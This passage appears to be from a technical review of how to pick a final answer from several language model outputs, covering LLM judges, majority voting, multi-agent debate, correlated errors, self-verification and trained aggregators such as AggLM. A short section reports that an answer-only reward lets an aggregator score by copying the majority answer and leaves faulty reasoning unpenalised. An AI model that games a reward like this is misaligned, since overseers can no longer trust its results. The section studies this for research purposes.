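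Individual pools give better evidence. When only one of six candidates was correct, the judge's first choice beat voting by 40.1 points. A random pick would succeed 16.7% of the time, too rarely to explain that advantage. When one to three of 16 candidates were correct, the advantage was 20.8 points. A random pick would succeed at most 18.8% of the time there, so the judge still showed some skill, but much less. When at least a quarter of the candidates were correct, voting beat the judge by 4.0 points with six candidates and 8.2 with 16.

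Across all pools, the judge's advantage over voting shrank as the pool grew, from 13.5 points with two candidates to 0.75 with 14 and −0.34 with 16. The last two results were not clearly different from zero. With two candidates, voting is no better than a single attempt because any disagreement is a tie. Larger pools give correct answers more chance to accumulate votes, and 16 solutions may also be harder for a judge to rank in one call. Zhao and colleagues found instead that their judge improved as the pool grew, but they checked each candidate separately up to 50 times.

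The comparison at different pool sizes tested only choosing the top-ranked candidate, so rank-weighted voting might still beat plain voting with 16 candidates. The gain from judging also depends on whether the solver reasoned. On the same questions with 16 candidates, DeepSeek's judging raised accuracy from 20.3% to 57.7% when Mimo had answered without reasoning, but only from 61.8% to 64.8% when Mimo had reasoned. The larger gain is weak evidence about self-verification, since a model that reasoned was correcting a different model that did not.

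Judging was cheap in small pools. Ji and colleagues estimate that it cost $0.10 to $0.39 per 1,000 additional correct answers with up to six candidates, and $6.28 with 14. With 16, judging produced no additional correct answers. They based these costs on the length of the stored prompts and replies, and assumed that 90% of the input would get a discounted rate for repeated text. The estimates seem to leave out the model's hidden reasoning, so the actual cost was probably higher.

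### Discussion can lose a correct answer

A system can also let several copies of a model discuss their answers. Ji and colleagues tested this on 2,450 medical questions from MedXpertQA, with three runs of each. In the "open committee", five agents answered separately, read one another's answers, evidence and confidence scores, and answered again. A final judge then read both rounds. In the "evidence board", a program pooled evidence from agents that had not discussed the question. The final judge read this evidence without seeing who had written it, how many agents had chosen each answer or which answer each item supported.

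| Method | Accuracy | Tokens, compared with one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 39.9% | 1.0 times |
| Vote of five | 41.1% | 5.0 times |
| Evidence board | 41.9% | 6.1 times |
| Open committee | 42.2% | 10.7 times |

The committee used more than twice as many tokens as the vote and gained 1.1 points. In the systems with several answers, accuracy was 13 to 14 points below the share of questions on which at least one agent started with the correct answer.

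Many of these answers were lost just as they would have been in a vote. When the most common initial answer was wrong and the correct one was in the minority, the committee returned the most common answer 73% of the time, and the board did so 60% of the time. Hiding the counts may have helped, although the two systems also differed in other ways.

In a separate test of four ways of connecting five agents, forcing every run to continue for six rounds of discussion brought no consistent gains, though it used 33 to 49 times as many tokens as a single agent. Under the usual stopping rule, at least 90% of the runs ended after one round. The five agents in the medical experiment were also copies of one model with sampling randomness turned off, so discussion may have helped them less than it would help a more varied group.

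### How good does a judge have to be?

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied debates between three models from different companies. The debate ended with two models against one on 686 of 1,754 questions. The lone model was right in 175 of these cases, or 25.5%.

This makes overturning the vote risky. If the two-model majority was right in all of the other 511 cases, a judge that picked the right side 70% of the time would fix about 120 votes and spoil about 150. It would have to be right more than 74.5% of the time to break even. The true threshold is probably a little lower, because both sides must sometimes have been wrong, and changing one wrong answer to another doesn't affect accuracy.

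He and colleagues found that using a language model as judge lowered overall accuracy, even though it recovered more of the correct minority answers than their own method did. Their method, a small statistical classifier, uses 22 features of the debate, such as whether the lone model kept its position and whether others changed sides without giving a reason. It improved accuracy on all six benchmarks, and when overturning a vote changed whether the final answer was correct, the change was from wrong to right 81.2% of the time.

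The classifier still relies partly on a language model's judgement, although the researchers present it as a way to avoid the blind spots that language models share. Eight of its 22 features come from GPT-4o's assessment of the arguments. For each benchmark, the researchers also chose the classifier threshold that gave the largest gain, which probably makes the results somewhat optimistic.

### Auditing the point where solutions diverge

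A judge might make fewer harmful changes if it only had to examine the steps on which candidates disagree. This is the idea behind AgentAuditor, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, introduced. It works as follows:

1. A model divides each candidate's reasoning into separate steps.
2. A program merges steps with similar meanings. Solutions that begin in the same way share a path and branch where they diverge, which produces a tree.
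3. At each branching point, the auditor reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch. It checks the facts, the logic and whether the steps respect the conditions of the problem. It also sees how many agents support each branch, but only as a hint.
4. If the auditor is confident, it follows the better branch and drops the others. If not, it keeps several branches and compares their full solutions at the end.

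In one example, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has eight, so they need three of each. One agent added all the slices together before converting them to pizzas, which fails because the two kinds of pizza have different numbers of slices. Another counted the host, Kate, as a seventh eater. Both solutions looked plausible as a whole, but the auditor was given the faulty step beside a correct alternative.

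The paper separates GSM8K and AMC (American Mathematics Competitions) problems where the majority is right from those where only a minority is. The solver in the table reads the candidates but works out the answer again.

| Problems | Majority voting | Language model as judge | Language model as solver | AgentAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, majority correct | 100% | 89.60% | 76.87% | 97.28% |
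| GSM8K, minority correct | 0% | 6.70% | 34.65% | 65.35% |
| AMC, majority correct | 100% | 83.33% | 75.00% | 91.67% |
| AMC, minority correct | 0% | 72.73% | 3.64% | 81.82% |

Two of these figures look like misprints. According to the text, AgentAuditor scores about nine points higher than the judge on minority-correct problems in both benchmarks. The AMC figures match this, but the judge's 6.70% on GSM8K doesn't and should probably be in the fifties. The solver's 3.64% on AMC may also be missing its first digit, since 63.64% is seven out of 11, and the judge's and AgentAuditor's scores in that row fit eight and nine out of 11. If the group contained only 11 problems, AgentAuditor got only one more right than the judge.

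AgentAuditor's own scores look good by the break-even test. On GSM8K, it lost 2.72% of the problems that voting got right and rescued 65.35% of the problems where only a minority of candidates were correct. It therefore raises accuracy if such problems make up more than about 4% of those where a correct answer is present. On AMC, the threshold is about 9%, compared with 19% for the ordinary judge.

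AgentAuditor's advantage over voting was smaller when a stronger model wrote the candidates. On GSM8K, the advantage was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.4 to 0.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which already scored over 92% with voting.

Part of AgentAuditor's advantage comes from training on problems whose majority answer is wrong. Yang and colleagues separated the effect of this training from that of auditing, using two sets of factual questions with three candidates per question.

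| Method | MuSiQue accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy | Recoverable errors fixed, MuSiQue | Recoverable errors fixed, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 29.8% | 59.9% | – | – |
| Language model as judge | 30.5% | 58.5% | 51.2% | 53.0% |
| AgentAuditor, prompt only | 32.3% | 60.9% | 43.2% | 36.6% |
| AgentAuditor, trained | 34.2% | 63.4% | 64.8% | 47.7% |

A recoverable error is a wrong vote for which at least one candidate was correct. The ordinary judge fixed more of these errors than the untrained auditor on both datasets but was less accurate overall, and on TriviaQA it was less accurate than voting. The untrained auditor must therefore have been more accurate because it overturned fewer correct votes. Neither method could fix most wrong votes, because no candidate was correct for 83% of them on MuSiQue and 76% on TriviaQA.

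### Looking for other evidence

Another way to challenge a vote is to collect more answers. Ma and Zhang generated eight additional responses and changed the original answer only if at least five of them agreed on a different one. When the same model wrote the extra responses, the answer changed in 1% of cases, and accuracy rose by 0.7 points. When the original vote was wrong, the new responses usually split or repeated the same wrong answer.

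Asking the model to verify its answers helped even less. In one test, it judged each of the five most frequent answers four times. The vote changed only when the model rejected the original answer all four times and accepted one alternative all four times. This rule raised accuracy by just 0.1 points.

Having the model write programs and then running them worked better. When at least six of eight programs had to agree, this method corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturned no correct ones. Help from a stronger model also raised accuracy, but had no clear advantage over using that model alone. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking raised the weakest model's accuracy from 69.6% to 83.6%, but scored 84.2% by itself with a vote over 16 of its own answers. When it helped GPT-OSS-20B, the best combined score was 1.8 points above its own, a difference that could be due to chance.

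The samples can also provide evidence beyond how often each answer appears. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B answer each MMLU-Pro question 128 times and divided the answers into 16 groups of eight. Each group voted for its most common answer. Groups whose answers agreed kept most of their vote, while divided groups passed more of theirs to groups with similar reasoning. Without using a judge, this raised accuracy from 40.7% with one equal vote per group to 42.2%. At least one group voted for the correct answer on 44.7% of the questions, so the method achieved about 38% of the possible gain over equal voting.

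The gain came from weighting groups by their internal agreement, which is partly a more detailed way of counting samples. Ten groups with low agreement can outvote six with high agreement, even when more individual samples support the six groups' answer. Some of the rescued answers may therefore have been outnumbered only among the groups and not among the 128 samples. The same small model's own estimates of whether its answers were true would not have helped, because they ranked correct answers above wrong ones only 47% of the time.

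## What do shared errors rule out, and do stronger models select better?

When a model produces no correct candidate for a question, it also tends to rate its wrong candidates highly, because the same model generates and judges them.

### Why candidates from one model fail together

When a model answers one question eight times, each attempt is an independent random draw, but results are correlated across many questions because the model's chance of success is high on some and near zero on others. One wrong answer is therefore a sign that the other seven are probably wrong too. Sampling again changes the wording and the reasoning steps, but not what the model learned in training.

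Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared repeated answers from one strong model with answers from six different models of similar accuracy. The correlation between errors was 0.80 for repeated answers from the one model and 0.42 for answers from different models. A correlation of 1 means two sets of answers are always wrong on the same questions, and 0 means their errors are unrelated.

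Voting over repeated samples can therefore make a wrong answer more likely. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, gave two small models the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. A vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single attempt on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This is possible because a question that the model gets right 10% of the time can lose only 10 points from voting, while one that it gets right 45% of the time can gain 55 if the wrong answers are split among several options.

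Using a different model as the judge removes only some of the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Some of this agreement is probably because one wrong option is more tempting than the rest. But pairs of accurate models agreed on their mistakes more than pairs of weak ones, even when they came from different companies.

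*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar overlap in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasts are an imperfect test, since when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

A judge with the same misconception as the solver will approve the solver's mistake. Kim and colleagues showed a simple form of this by using one model as the judge and marking other models' answers against its answers instead of the real key. Most models weaker than the judge looked more accurate than they were, because the judge had made many of the same mistakes. The method also penalised correct answers to questions that the judge had got wrong. A judge that reads the reasoning might notice some of these errors, but not all, as the earlier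 logarithm example showed.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, give a formula for how shared errors weaken a verifier. If a verifier would normally catch a fraction q of errors, but shares the cause of an error with probability s, it catches only q(1 − s). For example, a verifier that would normally catch 80% of errors catches 40% if it shares the misconception behind half of them. They suggest that a verifier working in a fresh context may share fewer causes than one that continues the original reasoning, but they have not tested this.

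### When every source is wrong

If a method always returns an answer that one of its sources gave, its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β, where β is Chen's symbol for the share of questions on which every source is wrong. When the sources are k attempts by one model, this ceiling is pass@k. The ceiling applies to any discussion that ends with one of the original answers, but not to synthesis, which can produce an answer that no source gave.

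Researchers often report the correlation between errors, but Chen proves that we cannot estimate β from it when there are three or more sources. A small example shows why. Three models, X, Y and Z, answer four questions in each of two tests.

| Question | Wrong in test A | Wrong in test B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | X, Y and Z |
| 2 | X and Y | X |
| 3 | X and Z | Y |
| 4 | Y and Z | Z |

In both tests, each model is wrong on two questions, and any two models are wrong together on exactly one. We would expect this much overlap from independent errors, so the correlation between any two models' errors is zero. Yet a perfect selector would score 100% on test A and 75% on test B. If models that are wrong together give the same wrong answer, voting reverses the order, scoring 25% on test A and 75% on test B.

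Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 providers in June 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 330 problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, the best single model scored 83.6%. All 67 models failed on 17 problems, so β was 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%) and the ceiling was 94.8%. A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation predicted a β of 2.1%, and one fitted to every pair of models predicted 2.3%. These predictions fell further below the measured β as the number of models grew. A few problems that every model fails have little effect on the correlation between any two models, but they determine β.

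Seventeen is a small number of problems, and some may be grading failures. A program graded the answers by matching them to the key, and Chen notes that this kind of grading can penalise wordy models. The best score, 83.6%, is also surprisingly low for 2026 models on this benchmark.

The ceiling also depends on question format. For each of 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer, so the ceiling was 100%. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked for written answers, every model failed on the same ten (12.7%). If enough models guess among four options, one is likely to be right by luck, which raises the ceiling even if no model can work out the answer. The same applies to repeated samples from one model, so pass@k on multiple-choice tests probably overstates how much a good judge could improve accuracy.

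A practical method may not reach the ceiling set by perfect selection. On a mixture of fairly easy benchmarks, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and a perfect choice of model for each question would have scored 96.7%. Chen asked GPT-5-mini to choose a model for each question from a description of their strengths. It chose the best overall model every time, so it gained nothing. However, it did not see the models' answers, which an aggregator does.

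### A selector that sometimes misses

Anchan and Sen's model adds an imperfect selector. Each sample fails with probability ε. With probability ρ, a single random draw decides the outcome for all N samples, so they are all right or all wrong together. Otherwise they succeed or fail independently. Whenever at least one sample is correct, the selector returns a correct answer with probability r. The probability of failure is then

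failure = 1 − r[ρ(1 − ε) + (1 − ρ)(1 − ε^N)]

The part in square brackets is the probability that at least one sample is correct. As N grows, ε^N shrinks to zero and the failure rate approaches

(1 − r) + rρε

If r = 0.9, ε = 0.4 and ρ = 0.3, the failure rate with unlimited samples is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.208, or 20.8% of questions. All the samples fail together on 12% of questions, and the selector misses a tenth of the remaining 88%, which adds 8.8 points.

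| Samples | Failure with r = 0.9 | Failure with a perfect selector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.9% | 23.2% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 13.8% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.0% |
| Unlimited | 20.8% | 12.0% |

Almost all the benefit of sampling comes from the first eight samples. After that, only a better selector or less overlap between errors would help. A perfect selector would lower the failure rate to 12%, while removing the shared errors with the same selector would lower it to 10%.

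Real errors are unlikely to fit the shared-draw model, in which samples are either fully tied together or fully independent. Anchan and Sen state that ρ alone does not determine the limit. In their voting example, the failure rate is 5.5% and the correlation is 0.12. The shared-draw model gives a limit of 0.7%, but other patterns of dependence with the same failure rate and correlation could give a limit anywhere from 0 to 3.1%.

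Assuming a constant r is probably too generous as well. Ji and colleagues found that their judge was least reliable on questions where correct candidates were rarest. A larger pool adds many such questions, with a single correct candidate among dozens of wrong ones, so the average r should fall as N grows.

### Polling on factual questions

*Consensus is Not Verification* asks whether agreement or confidence can stand in for a checker when nobody can verify the answer by calculation. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, gave five open models, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, 335 questions with two possible answers:

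- 100 factual questions from BoolQ
- 100 everyday scenarios from Com2Sense, which the model had to call sensible or not
- 100 forecasting questions about events after the models' training data ended
- 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam

Each model answered every question 25 times, and the researchers also pooled the five models' answers, giving 125 votes per question. They compared five rules for choosing the final answer: the plain vote, the most confident response, a vote weighted by confidence, a vote weighted by how popular the model expected its answer to be, and a rule called "surprisingly popular". No rule was consistently better than a single sample. The table shows the plain vote over 25 samples for four of the models.

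| Model | BoolQ, single and vote | Com2Sense, single and vote | Forecasting, single and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0%, 79.9% | 62.5%, 38.9% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1%, 80.0% | 65.0%, 41.2% | 49.3%, 45.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8%, 77.0% | 51.7%, 28.3% | 49.8%, 50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9%, 69.9% | 75.6%, 77.1% | 51.8%, 52.1% |

The large drops on Com2Sense look odd. For GPT-OSS-120B to fall from 65.0% to 41.2%, about 40% of its samples would have to be right on the questions the vote got wrong, even if every sample was right on the questions the vote got right. Such divided samples would be hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that raising the randomness of sampling changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. A difference in prompts or scoring may explain part of the drop. The scores on Humanity's Last Exam, mostly between 10% and 30%, also need careful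 interpretation. The exam's makers kept questions that leading models had failed, so scores below 50% are partly a result of how the questions were chosen.

On BoolQ and forecasting, voting changed little because the samples mostly repeated one another. On the forecasting questions, every rule did about as well as a coin toss. Counting the models' answers cannot add useful information about an event if none of the models has any.

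Stated confidence did not help either. On BoolQ, weighting votes by confidence changed the five models' scores by −3.2 to +4.0 points compared with plain voting, which is within the noise for 100 questions. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that a model's confidence was nearly as good an indicator of how often its answers agreed as of whether they were right. Models were much better at predicting how others would vote than at identifying the correct answer.

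The "surprisingly popular" rule is meant to use that skill by picking the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. Suppose 80% of people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average people expect 92% to say yes. The rule picks "no", which gets 20% of the votes instead of the predicted 8%, because a minority knows that the capital is Harrisburg and that most people will get it wrong. The rule needs such a minority. Repeated samples from one model are unlikely to contain one because they all draw on the same knowledge, and the researchers rarely found one among the five models.

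A model's confidence can also be measured from the probabilities it assigns to its answers, without asking it. Bahuguna did this for Qwen2.5-7B, looking at samples whose answer differed from the most common answer to the same question. In at least three-quarters of them, the model gave its chosen letter more than 20,000 times the probability of the next most likely letter. High confidence was somewhat more common in correct answers across different questions, but not among answers to the same question, which is the comparison needed to choose among candidates.

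To test whether shared knowledge explains the agreement, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D for each. No choice was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (complete agreement). Shared knowledge can't explain this agreement, so the models evidently also share habits in how they choose.

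These experiments are strong evidence against treating agreement as proof. They are weaker evidence about implicit verification, because the main prompts called for only a yes or no and none of the five rules uses written reasoning as input.

### When a model can recognise a fact it cannot recall

*The Future of Facts* finds a generation-verification gap for facts, even though checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as stating it. The gap appears only for facts that a model has partly learned.

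Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, who wrote the paper, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. They tested repeatedly whether each model could state the fact, accept the right answer and reject a wrong one. Three stages appeared:

1. With very little exposure, the model could neither state nor recognise the fact.
2. With more, it recognised the right answer but could not yet produce it.
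3. With enough, it usually managed both, and the gap closed.

Later training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because the models' ability to state a fact declined faster than their ability to recognise it. When the researchers changed a fact and trained on the new version, models began to state the new answer but still accepted the old one. The new training text did not include any statement that the old answer was now false. A judge in this state could approve two contradictory candidates.

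The same stages appeared in larger commercial models. GPT-5.4, at a low reasoning setting, gave the correct final score of basketball games from around 2013 about half the time. It accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If the two judgements are independent, then given one right and one wrong score, it would accept only the right one 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2.4% of the time, and both or neither the remaining 28%. Share prices, which many sources repeat, mostly showed no gap because the models knew them well, while lottery numbers never fully reached the third stage. More reasoning effort did not close the gap, as one might expect if the model lacks a fact and cannot deduce it.

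Models would probably find it harder to judge their own candidates than the ones in these tests, where the researchers supplied the wrong answers. A model's own wrong answers are the ones it finds most plausible. A test with music charts gives some idea of the difference. Models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the stated rank a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

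### Do stronger models catch their own mistakes?

Better generators' correct solutions seem to be easier to verify, but their wrong ones are harder. The first result would make sense if clearly written solutions are easier to recognise, as Zhao and colleagues suggested in explaining implicit scaling.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 14 open models and GPT-4o judge one another's solutions on 12 benchmarks, with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions where possible. When the solutions came from stronger models, judges accepted correct ones slightly more often but rejected wrong ones much less often. A strong model's mistakes are harder to spot because the reasoning around them is mostly sound, whereas a weak model's are often obvious. Problem difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop in rejections, because the rate at which judges rejected wrong solutions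 showed no consistent relationship with difficulty.

Filtering can help a weak generator more than a strong one. Using GPT-4o as the judge closed 75.7% of the accuracy gap between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B. Better solvers were also better judges on problems of medium difficulty, but solving ability made little difference on easy problems.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of self-verification, covering 37 open models on nine kinds of task. It measures verifier gain, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the solver's own accuracy. This estimates how much accuracy would improve by sampling solutions until the verifier accepts one.

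This measure can mislead when comparing strong and weak models, since strong models tend to have smaller gains simply because they have fewer errors to remove. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. If the solver is right 60% of the time, 77.1% of the accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 17.1 points. If the solver is right 90% of the time, the same verifier produces a gain of only 5.3 points.

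Lu and colleagues found that self-verification brought the smallest gains, and almost none for the strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. Models that solved more problems also accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers, which suggests a real weakness in self-verification. Training in reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3 models by 35.4% on average, but also made them more likely to approve their own mistakes.

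A likely reason is that reasoning models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from two older model families. The errors that remain have often survived one check by the same model, so a second check of the same kind can catch fewer of them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) also report in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* that training a model to solve a task better did not make it correspondingly better at verifying its own answers.

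Lu and colleagues also found larger gains on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions that test knowledge. A finished Sudoku grid is quick to check, but a claim about chemistry usually isn't unless the judge already knows the answer.

### A gap that widens while selection improves

*The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain, 2026) measured how well two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash, select among their own answers, using eight samples for each of 86 AIME problems. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer on 47 problems (54.7%) but chose a correct one on only 36 (41.9%). It recovered 36% of its headroom, and Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%.

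These figures imply that a single attempt by GPT-5.4-mini was right about 35% of the time. On problems that had a correct candidate, a random pick would have been correct about 63% of the time, while the model's choice was correct 77% of the time. The model therefore selected better than chance, but it still chose a wrong answer on 11 of these problems. Its single-attempt accuracy is lower than the 43.9% that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 averaged on AIME 2025, so GPT-5.4-mini may have been running with little extended reasoning. Neither model was its maker's strongest.

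Jain reports that the stronger generator had the larger absolute gap between the problems it could solve and those for which it selected a correct answer, and concludes that the gap widens with capability. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and a wider gap does not necessarily mean worse selection, because the gap is the headroom multiplied by the share of it that the model fails to recover. In this invented example, the stronger model selects better and still has the wider gap.

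| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 35% | 40% |
| At least one of eight correct | 55% | 70% |
| Headroom | 20 points | 30 points |
| Share of headroom recovered | 36% | 43% |
| Accuracy after selection | 42.2% | 52.9% |
| Remaining gap | 12.8 points | 17.1 points |

The gap widens because the stronger model finds many more correct answers, while its ability to select them improves less. The gap can't widen indefinitely. If a model is right on 97% of single attempts and 99% of problems have a correct candidate, even a random pick leaves a gap of only two points. A widening gap is therefore most likely on benchmarks that are hard for the models, where extra samples find many new correct answers.

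Stronger models do generally seem to be better judges. In Lu and colleagues' study, they were better at judging solutions from other model families, even though they approved more of their own mistakes. They lack an independent check on their own work, and a model does not automatically gain one by solving more problems.

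## Can training make a model a better aggregator?

Small models often aggregate badly when they are only prompted to do it. In 2025, Qi and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model read five candidates from a 7-billion-parameter one and give a single answer. It averaged 28.7% over five sets of mathematics problems, which was worse than both voting (49.7%) and a single attempt by the larger model (45.5%).

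Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model from 2025, did better. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) asked it to read eight of its own solutions and then write a single solution. It averaged 41.5% on four competitions, compared with 42.4% for voting. The form of the task seems to matter, though. When Toshniwal and colleagues asked the same model to return the number of the best candidate, it averaged 37.9% on three competitions, barely above a single attempt (36.1%) and well below voting (47.0%). They suspect that such a small model is too specialized in solving problems to follow instructions for selecting. If so, training may help partly by teaching the model what the task is, rather than how to judge solutions.

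### Learning from checkable answers

Most of the training methods here use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Each input is a problem with several candidate solutions. The model writes a group of responses to it, and each response gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. Training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If two responses out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct one is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that input.

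Because the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can earn it by checking the reasoning, solving the problem again, or repeating the most frequent answer. Training strengthens whichever method works on the training examples, so what the model learns depends heavily on the choice of candidate sets.

### Easy and hard sets

Zhao and colleagues built their training data for AggLM, their trained version of Qwen3-1.7B, in four steps:

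1. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 128 solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems.
2. A program divided each problem's solutions into 16 sets of eight.
3. It labelled a set hard if the most frequent answer was wrong, and easy otherwise.
4. The training mixture kept every hard set and added half as many easy ones.

A full attempt is more than 10,000 tokens long, so the aggregator read only the solutions the model wrote up after its thinking. The table compares AggLM with other ways of using the same eight candidates. Each competition has only 30 problems, but the scores for voting, the prompted model and AggLM are averages over 16 candidate sets per problem.

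| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 50.9% | 35.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Majority voting | 67.9% | 45.9% | 29.0% | 26.7% |
| Prompted Qwen3-1.7B | 63.6% | 44.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| AggLM | 70.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Pass@8 | 76.5% | 61.4% | 36.7% | 44.3% |

On average, AggLM beat voting by 4.1 points and the prompted model by 5.1. It recovered about 62% of the headroom, compared with 43% for voting and 39% for the prompted model.

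The mixture of sets turned out to be crucial.

| Easy sets for every 100 hard ones | Average over the four competitions |
|---|---|
| No training | 41.5% |
| 0 | 41.7% |
| 5 | 45.7% |
| 10 | 46.4% |
| 20 | 45.9% |
| 50 | 46.5% |
| 270 (all of them) | 43.0% |

When the training data includes every easy set, a model can earn the reward on nearly three-quarters of the examples by repeating the most frequent answer, so training does little to discourage this.

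Training on hard sets alone barely helped. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model rarely earning a reward on hard sets, which leaves it little to learn from. But adding just one easy set for every 20 hard ones produced most of the improvement, and so few easy sets can't have made rewards much more common. A more likely reason is that the most frequent answer in a hard set is always wrong. A model trained only on hard sets could learn to avoid the most frequent answer, which would hurt it on ordinary problems, and a few easy sets may be enough to prevent this.

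The variety of sets mattered much less. Two sets per problem worked nearly as well as 16 (46.3% against 46.5%), so the training could have used considerably less compute.

### What AggLM learned

AggLM's advantage over voting was largest when even the most frequent answer had only a few votes. When most candidates agreed, the two methods did about equally well. AggLM also worked with numbers of candidates it had not seen in training. On three of the four competitions, it did better with eight candidates than voting did with 16.

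AggLM also worked on candidates from a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, averaging 68.9% against 65.3% for voting and 65.7% for the prompted 1.7B model. Nearly all of the gain over voting came from HMMT, and on AIME it was at most one point. AggLM scored 79.7% on AIME 2025, although the model it started from solves only 35.7% of those problems by itself. Most of its correct answers must therefore have come from the candidates.

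AggLM had little advantage over the prompted model when the candidates were weak. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote the solutions with thinking switched off, AggLM averaged 19.9%, well above voting (12.4%) but only 1.2 points above the prompted model. A single attempt by Qwen3-1.7B with thinking switched on averages 33.0%, so AggLM would probably have done much better by ignoring the weak candidates and solving the problems from scratch. Farmanfarmaian found the same for an untrained model given four wrong candidates. Training evidently did not teach AggLM to start again when the candidates were poor. In the main tests, it wrote about as much as before training, which was about a third of what the model writes when solving a problem from scratch.

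AggLM could still reach an answer that no candidate had. In one printed example, the problem asks for a + b, where a√b is the area of a triangular region. None of the eight candidates had the right sum. AggLM calculated an area of 507√3, which gives 510. Its reasoning then mentions the other solutions' answers of 15, 28 and 508 and the option of switching to 508, but it kept 510, which is correct. Zhao and colleagues present this as combining useful strategies from the candidates, but AggLM could equally have solved the problem from scratch. The written solution also gives the wrong coordinates for two vectors, although the area is right, and a reward that depends only on the final answer doesn't penalise such errors.

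Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the gains came simply from training on more problems. They trained the solver on the same problems, without candidates, and its average accuracy on a single attempt rose by only 1.5 points. The extra problems alone are therefore unlikely to explain AggLM's 5.1-point gain over the prompted model. A stricter test would have been to vote over the newly trained solver's answers, since voting could have magnified its small improvement.

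In the main experiments, the solver and the aggregator started as the same model, but only the aggregator received further training. A single model trained for both jobs aggregated almost as well, averaging 45.7%, compared with 46.5% for the model trained only to aggregate.

### A small aggregator for a larger model

In the Sample Set Aggregator of Qi and colleagues, a larger model writes the candidates and is not trained, while a separate model with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters learns to aggregate them. This suits commercial models that users can query but not retrain. Each training example was a set of five candidates for one GSM8K or MATH problem, and the researchers did not balance easy and hard sets. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.05 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 for anything else.

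The trained 3-billion-parameter version averaged 56.1%, compared with 28.7% for the prompted model. The smallest trained version reached 54.7%, and both trained versions beat voting (49.7%). Zhao and colleagues call Qi and colleagues' gains modest and suggest that the method lacked a balanced mixture and a reasoning model to start from. However, the 3-billion-parameter version's 6.4-point lead over voting is larger than AggLM's 4.1-point lead, although the two used different problems and models.

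The two aggregators seem to work differently. AggLM writes thousands of tokens before it answers, while the Sample Set Aggregator mostly copies a candidate after writing very little, so any checking it does is almost all unwritten. Qi and colleagues also trained a version of the Sample Set Aggregator that had to answer immediately. With five candidates it scored 53.9%, against 55.2% for a version with room to reason, and with ten candidates it scored 55.4% against 55.0%.

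Training with eight candidates instead of five lowered the average score. The researchers suggest that larger sets contain more repeated answers, so the model learns to follow the majority.

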